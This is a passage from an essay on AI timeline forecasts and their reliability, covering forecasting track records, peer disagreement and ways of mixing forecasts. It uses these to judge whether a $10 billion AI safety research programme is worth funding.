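| AI researchers, all tasks, if everyone who didn't reply gave 0% | 3.8% by about 2032 | 0.16% |
| The doubter | 2% by the end of 2036 | 0.3% |

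The rows describe different events, and a system that could only do AI research might be less dangerous than one that could do every job, so using a single conditional risk is a simplification. But the differences between the groups matter less than the assumptions about what a dollar of safety work achieves. The share in the last row is 25 times that in the first, while Kosonen's and Jones's assumptions differ by a factor of about 800. If Kosonen is right, the programme is worth its cost in every row. On Jones's assumption, the first $10 billion removes only about 0.012% of the risk, so the programme just breaks even on the Metaculus forecast and isn't worth its cost on any of the others.

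These forecasts make it hard to reject the programme on the ground that AI isn't coming. If the programme removed 1% of the risk, the dismissal threshold would be about 0.6%, and even the researchers' 10% chance of full automation by 2037 is about seventeen times that. A doubter who discarded all the surveys as uninformative, because their answers move by decades when the wording changes, would still have the prior from the history of AI research. Davidson's central figure for the coming decade was 2.6%, and even the bottom of his preferred range, 0.9%, is above the threshold.

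## How accurate such forecasts have been

Nobody has much of a track record at forecasting thirty years ahead, because someone who made her first such forecast at 30 would be 60 before she learned the result. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from how well today's forecasters have predicted the next year or two and how well earlier generations predicted the next few decades. Success over one year may come from following the news closely, which helps little with 2050. Earlier generations did forecast decades ahead, but about other technologies and usually with less care.

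Old predictions are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that vague wording can make it impossible to judge whether a forecast was right. Few old predictions came with probabilities, so scorers usually count hits and misses, but a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Most studies also score claims that something will happen, whereas people who dismiss AI risk because they think transformative AI is far off are claiming that something won't happen soon. They need to know how often confident claims of that kind turn out to be wrong.

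### Forecasts of twenty years or more

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some of the few long-range forecasts that include probabilities. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists in the subject, to estimate the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers once the 25 years were over, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

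They used the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which a change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
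| Other participants' average Brier score, all periods | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Changes that happened after specialists gave them less than 50% | 2% | 9% |

The nuclear specialists clearly did better than the other participants. At 10 and 25 years, they also easily beat the strategies of always predicting no change and always giving the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with time.

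Some people can therefore forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions from so small a study. Forecasters also gave probabilities in steps of 10%, and about two-thirds of all answers were zero. These steps were too coarse to show whether events that people consider 1% or 2% likely happen that rarely.

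Participants who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years mostly raised that figure too little for longer periods. A steady 10% chance per five years compounds to about 41% over 25 years. If AI forecasters make the same mistake, a skeptic who has thought mainly about the next five years will underestimate the chance over the next 25 years.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years. The nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance, and the others gave 13%. Nobody used them, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that, as a matter of logic, forecasters who are more dismissive of a danger than everyone else will score better until it occurs.

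### Forecasts of technology

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged whether each had come true. A technology counted if anyone in the world had tested a finished system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. The predictions averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

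Kott and Perconti also report that an earlier study by Richard Albright found a similar gap. He examined forecasts that one group made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of the others. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the cost and performance of computing, which were already established and which forecasters could extend. AI has such trends too, but forecasters disagree about what level of performance would transform the world.

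Another study they cite, by Fye and colleagues, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast could be off by at most six years. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline. It seems much easier to predict that something will be possible within a few decades than to predict when.

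The 76% figure also makes the forecasts look better in some ways than they were. Many of the predictions, such as a precision-guided mortar round, continued existing lines of development. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared without being predicted, which they consider perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. This limitation matters here because someone who wrongly dismisses a technology also fails to predict one that later appears.

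### Two readings of the futurists

Predictions about AI resemble the bold claims of futurists more than they resemble forecasts of better mortar rounds. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not for their accuracy. He considered only predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov but not by Heinlein, some of whose correct predictions were very safe, such as that nobody would have invented time travel.

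The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group, taken from Wikipedia's list of futurists, much more harshly. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, Michio Kaku 3% and Ray Kurzweil 7%, though admirers had credited Kurzweil with 86%.

Luu also thinks Karnofsky scored too generously. Karnofsky left out near misses, which Luu would count as misses, and Arb gave credit for statements so hedged that Luu would have refused to score them. But Luu accepts that the three novelists would still do significantly better than his futurists under stricter scoring. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which forecasters to count, and neither group clearly resembles the people who forecast AI today. Karnofsky argues that today's forecasters work much harder, state probabilities and consider objections. Luu replies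 that a probability adds nothing if the reasoning behind it is poor.

Luu's explanation of the errors is more useful than his percentages. Kurzweil assumed that growth would keep accelerating in almost every field. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year per year within a decade. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years a year. Any forecast that depends on an accelerating trend, including some versions of the AI Futures Model, could make the same error. The people Luu found more accurate, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail, though he admits he picked them from memory because they had been right.

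Even Luu's figures don't support complete dismissal. If a forecast of transformative AI within ten years were only as reliable as Kaku's predictions, it would have a 3% chance of being right, which is five times the 0.6% dismissal threshold for a $10 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk. The hit rate could reasonably be put lower, since transformative AI is a bolder prediction than most of Kaku's, but it takes a very long record of failures to establish a very low rate. Under Laplace's rule, it takes 165 straight failures to bring the chance of success next time below 0.6%. Someone who starts with a lower probability needs fewer failures, but then her confidence comes mostly from her starting point.

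### Famous mistakes

The best-known failures in AI forecasting date from the field's early years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. An Open Philanthropy review that Karnofsky summarises found that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. The common complaint that experts have always said human-level AI was just around the corner is therefore exaggerated, since they made this mistake mainly in one period and many of them learned from it. Still, the people who made it knew more about AI than anyone else at the time.

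Physicists made the opposite mistake about nuclear energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech, which by his own account started him thinking about how a chain reaction might work, and Fermi's reactor ran nine years later.

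Forecasts of disaster have failed too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Luu reports that when this didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

Such stories can't show which mistake is more common, because people remember them selectively. They remember Rutherford's remark because he was eminent and events refuted him so quickly, but they have forgotten the physicists who dismissed ideas that never worked. Simon and Ehrlich remain famous because of the same selection.

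*Futurism's Track Record*, a note based on reading many old predictions and histories of invention, suggests that educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become technologically feasible. Futurists have judged feasibility much better but have often expected things too soon, and nobody has been good at predicting the social consequences. These are impressions, not the results of a systematic survey, but the part about dates fits the poor results that Fye and colleagues found.

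### The persuasion tournament

Selection is less of a problem when organisers write down the questions before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave probabilities for a range of dangers and tried to change one another's minds.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups differed less about whether AGI would arrive by then. According to an analysis that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, though only five of them answered. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of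 AGI by 2100 gives a rough conditional risk of 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3.4% for the experts. Most of their disagreement about extinction this century was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived.

Some of these long-range forecasts were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% for "transformative AI" (defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year) by 2070. When they were asked about the same growth by 2100 without any mention of AI, their median was 3%, although an event can't be less likely over a longer period. The AI experts were more inconsistent, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

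By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
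| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more on every question. The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four tested the same kind of AI system in the same three years, so they may amount to little more than one independent result, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 3.

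Another reason for caution is that the specialists were too optimistic about climate technology, which the tournament also covered. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect a lot of progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across all the questions the institute could score, the two groups were about equally accurate.

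The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and how worried they were about extinction. It had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recently, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own, with what happened between early 2025 and October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly expected progress a little too soon. According to Todd, what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen.

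| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
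| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The largest error was about mathematics. More than a thousand AI researchers answered the 2024 survey, and the median respondent expected AI to take about thirty years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Less than two years later, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and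 finding new ideas.

Even *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that many readers found extreme, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would bring in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

Todd's evidence is limited because he chose which forecasts to score and several of the errors have the same source. AI progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. A forecaster who misjudged that one question would have been too low on most of the tests. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. He had thought of a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, but it is a doubling, equivalent to a rise from 10% to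 20%.

Other forecasters did well over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's survey of predictions for the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

The last row of the table matters most for forecasts of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. People who expected the economy to carry on much as before were right, even though AI became far more capable than most of them had predicted. Revenue from AI did grow faster than the superforecasters expected, but it is still small compared with the whole economy.

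### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore the probabilities that forecasters give for an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI. She can count similar past events, but there are none. She can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technology and government. Or she can ask people to trust her judgment, in which case the figure is a guess. Such guesses varied widely in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to show on the graph.

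They argue that good judgment in other areas doesn't help, because no realistic record could show who is right about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With Brier scores, it would take about a trillion.

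Fewer forecasts are needed if both forecasters predict the same events, because their luck on the ordinary ones cancels out. By a rough calculation, a hundred thousand forecasts would then be enough under the logarithmic rule, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. But nobody can observe a thousand opportunities for AI to destroy humanity, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this risk.

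They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between several low figures has a reason to report one of the higher ones.

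Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies mainly to estimates of the risk if the technology arrives, and much less to the probability that it arrives. They accept that AI milestones can be forecast and that a good record on past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting future ones. They object to how the milestones are defined. Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it had little relevance to policy.

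They also thought that if anyone's estimates of AI risk deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, not the AI experts'. Later results weaken this view. The experts forecast AI progress more accurately, and there was no sign in the tournament that accurate forecasters of any kind held a particular view about extinction.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government that refuses to state a probability still has to act as if it had one. Suppose it believes the $10 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk, but turns it down because it doesn't trust any of the figures. If it values American lives in the usual way, that decision makes sense only if the chance that the technology arrives and catastrophe follows is below about 0.03%, so the government has relied on a low probability without having to defend it.

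Narayanan and Kapoor say that a liberal state owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts, and that a stranger's guess doesn't count as one. This is a good argument against banning the open release of AI models based on a survey. It is a much weaker argument against paying for research, which restricts nobody and costs each American about $30. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

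But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. Their claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and they left the argument for it to a later essay.

### How far the record should move a doubter

The recent record is a reason to raise low probabilities for advances in AI capabilities, and the tournament gives a rough idea of how far. Suppose a doubter gave 95% of the weight to the superforecasters' 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and 5% to the AI experts' 9%, giving an overall probability of 1.4%. If she treats the four surprises as a single piece of evidence favouring the experts by a factor of 3, her probability rises to 2.1%. If she treats them as independent, it rises to 7.2%. The lower figure is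 easier to defend, because the surprises were closely related and the specialists were too optimistic about climate technology. She might reasonably go higher still, since both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, but four results are too few to show by how much.

A factor of 3 would not change a firm sceptic's decision about the $10 billion programme. If she starts at 0.1% and thinks the recent surprises were three times as likely if transformative AI is near, she ends up at 0.3%, still below the 0.6% threshold. She would reach the threshold only if she thought the surprises were about six times as likely. For someone who starts at 0.5%, a factor of 1.2 is enough.

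The record gives less reason to raise a low probability that depends on slow economic change. A doubter may expect AI to become very capable by 2036 and still give transformative AI only a 2% chance, because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Forecasters who expected such a delay have so far been right about GDP and employment. But a company or government could use very capable AI to become powerful before the economy had changed much, and the 2% estimate doesn't cover that possibility.

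## What disagreement among forecasters should do to one's own probability

AI forecasters have had years to hear one another's arguments, and they still disagree by decades. Early in 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI resembling a new country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Someone who can't tell who is right still needs a probability to act on.

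Toby Ord discusses both men in his March 2026 essay for Forethought. He argues that most people should hold *broad timelines*, which spread the probability of transformative AI over several decades, rather than side with either.

### The case for a wide spread

Ord's first reason against settling on a narrow range of years is that well-informed people from different fields disagree, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that any of the people who disagree sees the matter more clearly.

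Ord's second reason is that most of these forecasters have wide distributions themselves. In March, Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later, so a government that planned only for the likeliest term would probably be planning for the wrong one.

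Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, and he gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. These figures imply that the chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't happened yet, is about 4.4% until 2031, 6.5% from 2031 to 2038, and 1.8% over the next nine decades. He gave a reason to expect the drop after 2038 in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. If larger models haven't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, it may need conceptual breakthroughs, which are hard to schedule.

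Some of the disagreement is only apparent. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another stresses that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but both statements are true under Ord's distribution.

He also worries about what happens when a named year passes uneventfully. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many news outlets reported this as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

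### How much weight to give people who disagree

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill equally and each works out the share. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Adam Elga and David Christensen have defended versions of the *equal-weight view*, according to which each friend should now think the other's answer as likely to be right as her own. Thomas Kelly defended the *steadfast view* in 2005, according to which a friend who did the sum correctly may keep her answer, because the other's mistake doesn't weaken her reasons.

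Both views have problems. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some event, and one peer says 20% while the other says 80%. If they split the difference at 50%, the one who reasoned well makes her forecast worse. But the steadfast view gives little practical help, because someone who has reasoned badly will usually think she has reasoned well.

If the second friend had said that each share was $450, anyone could have rejected the figure because it is more than the whole bill. A sceptic who calls forecasts of early transformative AI absurd would need a similarly simple check showing that it can't arrive soon. Researchers who know the field well have looked for an obstacle that would prevent that, and they disagree about whether there is one.

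Ord's conclusion doesn't require giving every forecaster's view equal weight. A person can trust her own judgment far more than anyone else's and still end up with a much wider probability distribution than she started with, as a worked example shows.

### Mixing three forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is a *mixture*, which averages the probabilities people give for each date. The next table shows a mixture of the doubter's forecast and those of two other invented forecasters, one who expects transformative AI early and one whose forecast falls in between.

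| By the end of | Early | Middle | Doubter | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | 4% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 2031 | 65% | 15% | 1% | 27% |
| 2036 | 85% | 40% | 2% | 42% |
| 2046 | 95% | 65% | 10% | 57% |
| 2056 | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| 2076 | 99% | 90% | 55% | 81% |

The mixture's median is 2042, but its 80% interval begins in 2028 and ends after 2076. Both tails remain after averaging because one forecaster who gives a tail a high probability is enough to keep it in the mixture. The early forecaster contributes almost 12 of the 13 percentage points for 2028. The doubter gives a 45% chance that AI arrives after 2076 or never, which alone gives the mixture a 15% chance of this. Averaging the three median dates instead would give 2047 and leave out both tails.

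Now suppose the doubter keeps 90% of the weight for her own forecast and gives the other two 5% each. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2036 becomes

0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% + 0.05 × 85% ≈ 8%,

four times what it was. If the early forecaster makes the same concession, her figure falls only from 85% to 79%. Small concessions matter much more to someone whose case for doing nothing rests on a very low probability.

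Taking the geometric mean of the odds, instead of averaging the probabilities, gives lower figures. The three forecasters' odds for 2036 are about 5.7, 0.67 and 0.02. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.43, which is a probability of 30%, compared with 42% from averaging the probabilities. This method gives extreme forecasts much more influence. If the doubter had said one in a million, the combined probability would have been 1.5%, while the ordinary average would hardly have changed.

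The ordinary average makes sense if one forecaster has the right model and nobody knows which. Averaging the odds makes more sense if all three have the same evidence and differ through random errors of judgment. The dispute about AI looks more like the first case, since people such as Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how the technology works. Both methods give a result far above the doubter's 2%.

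### Who counts as a peer

Anyone can get the answer she wants from a mixture of forecasts by choosing whose to include. Commenters on Chappell's essay disagreed about whether AI forecasters had earned any deference. If a sceptic counts as peers only those who find early arrival absurd, she learns nothing from their agreement. A better test of whom to include is how well forecasters did on questions that both sides accepted before anyone knew the answers.

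On recent AI progress, that test favours AI experts and company leaders over superforecasters, because Todd found that superforecasters underestimated it most. But an AI expert who predicts the next benchmark results well may deserve less weight than an economist on how quickly AI will change the economy.

Access to private information doesn't resolve the disagreement either. In a late November conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that AI research would speed itself up explosively over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's estimate is lower mainly because he doubts AI could produce many years' worth of progress in a few months with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data.

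Both men thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to require a plan. They are right when the question is whether to dismiss the risk, because even Erdil's 10% is far above the 0.6% dismissal threshold for the $10 billion programme.

### Counting the same evidence several times

A mixture of forecasts should also allow for forecasters who rely on one another. METR's November report on Anthropic prompted several forecasters to revise their estimates, and these forecasters know one another well. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay about it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote much of his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. A few days later, the mathematician Olle Häggström said he was shortening his timelines and that Patel's interview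 with Paul Christiano had pushed him further in that direction (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström 2026).

Double counting evidence can be badly misleading. Suppose the doubter judges that METR's findings are four times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as they are if it doesn't. Her probability rises from 2% to about 7.5%. She then hears that five forecasters have read the report and shortened their timelines. If she treats each revision as new evidence of the same strength, she multiplies her odds by four another five times and reaches about 99%.

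The revisions are still useful to a reader, especially one who can't assess the evidence herself, because an expert's reaction helps her judge how strong it is. But six people's reactions to one report can't make the report more reliable. To limit double counting, forecasters can publish two figures, one based on their own reasoning and another that takes account of what everyone else thinks. Readers can then combine only the first kind.

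The report itself also leaves room for doubt. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that parts of it were redacted and that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had an interest in appearing to accelerate. But METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it shared its main conclusions about risk freely. Cotra adds that Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. That is better evidence than an interview with an executive would be, because companies can face legal claims over misleading statements in such filings.

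### Should people plan mainly for early arrival?

Some readers accept Ord's case for broad timelines but reply that most people should still plan for AI to arrive early, because their work would matter more if it did. Fewer people would have prepared, and the world would look more like today's, which would make it easier to choose useful projects. Early arrival may also be more dangerous. These readers add that work aimed at the next few years usually remains useful if AI comes later, while a fifteen-year project is wasted if AI comes in three years.

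The strength of this argument depends on the probability of early arrival. With Ord's one in five chance of arrival within five years, work has to achieve four times as much in the early case as in the later one for the early case to account for half of the work's expected value. That is plausible. With the doubter's 1% for the same period, it would have to achieve 99 times as much.

Ord agrees that governments should hedge more against early arrival. He thinks the professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival. His counterexample is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. On his timeline, it has a one in five chance of coming too late, which reduces its expected value by about a fifth. New organisations and research fields take years to grow but can eventually achieve many times more than a quick project. In July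 he said that even losing half the expected value would matter little if the project otherwise had ten times the impact.

His solution is a portfolio, in which people specialise in what they do best and each plausible date has somebody preparing for it. That suits a government or a large funder better than an individual, who can't see what everyone else is doing. Betting on early arrival also has drawbacks that people who argue from leverage tend to leave out. The public may stop listening if the predicted year passes without incident, and a company that believes AI is imminent has an excuse to hurry.

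### The revisions of November 2026

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, observed in a 2025 essay that "long" timelines had become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines typically expected advanced AI in ten to twenty years, while those with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty. By 2025, short timelines meant within about five years, and many people with long timelines expected human-level AI in ten or twenty. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, which would once have counted as a short timeline.

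Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive changed again in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have said it was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expected it by 2030 and thought it might come in 2027. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project had already moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

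Others updated less, or by different amounts on different questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. As the section on computing power described, Tadepalli thought METR's findings had no bearing on that later step.

Large revisions can be rational, but they should be rare. Suppose a forecaster now gives an event a 2% probability, and let q be the chance that she will one day give it 50%. If she is well calibrated, the event will happen in half the cases where she reaches 50%, so those cases contribute q/2 to its probability. That contribution can't exceed 2%, so q is at most 4%. If she does move from 2% to 50%, either she met a surprise that she should have given at most a 4% chance, or she was overconfident before.

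Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) suspects the second explanation in many cases. He thinks the revisions went in the right direction but should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace and there was not much reason to expect METR to find otherwise. He also thinks some people have gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher that year at a little under 50%.

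If a forecaster can predict that she will shorten her timeline next year, she should shorten it now. Toner's history suggests that many people failed to do this. But the direction has not always been easy to predict. Over the year to February 2026, the Metaculus forecast moved later by two years. Ord notes that between 2023 and March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution moved later while Erdil's moved earlier.

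A fast revision is justified if the new evidence would have been much less likely if the old view were right. Patel's essay is a useful test because he explains what changed his mind. AI systems could not add reliably in 2023, but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In one summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February.

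AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence for short timelines than it seems, because computers can check proofs and someone with long timelines could have expected AI to do well there. Ord has argued that AI is automating proof but shows very little sign of generating powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI research needs fewer such questions than mathematics does. An AI company mostly wants methods that make its models measurably better, whether or not anyone understands why they work.

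Cindy Wu objected that someone must first find a measure that can't be gamed, and that this is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also described a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

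This makes rapid progress in AI research more plausible. But Patel also claims that such AI would soon match the best experts in every field, which requires the same methods to work where results are slow or hard to measure. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they examined useful, so a large change in one's probability is easier to justify for the first claim than for the second.

Ord gave his latest figures in the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded on 2 July 2026, four months before METR's report. His median was still 2038, and his interval still ran from about three years to more than a hundred. He thought it credible that AI would set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself, but that it probably wouldn't, and he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. By his own argument he should now move his forecast somewhat earlier, since several of the people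 whose views he weighs have done so, but not nearly as far as they have. In the table above, if the early forecaster became certain of arrival by the end of 2028 and the others didn't move, the mixture's probability for that date would rise from 13% to only 35%.

### Waiting for better evidence

Ord warns governments against planning for the most convenient outcome and against waiting until the experts agree. He thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

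Waiting is sometimes reasonable. Scientists can often detect tremors and swelling ground before a volcano erupts, so a mayor with buses and an evacuation plan might sensibly keep people at home until those signs appear. This works because the warning usually comes early enough that acting on it still brings most of the benefit.

The same test applies to the $10 billion safety programme. Assume again that it removes 1% of the risk and that the conditional risk is 5%. Its benefit is then worth $1,650 billion if transformative AI arrives, so with an arrival credence of a, starting now is worth a × $1,650 billion minus the $10 billion cost. A government that waits pays only if a warning comes, but a late start keeps only a share s of the benefit. If a warning always precedes arrival and there are no false alarms, waiting is better when

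s > 1 − 10(1 − a)/(1,650a).

| Arrival credence | Net value of starting now | Share a late start must keep for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2% (the doubter, by the end of 2036) | $23 billion | 70% |
| 20% (Ord, within five years) | $320 billion | 98% |

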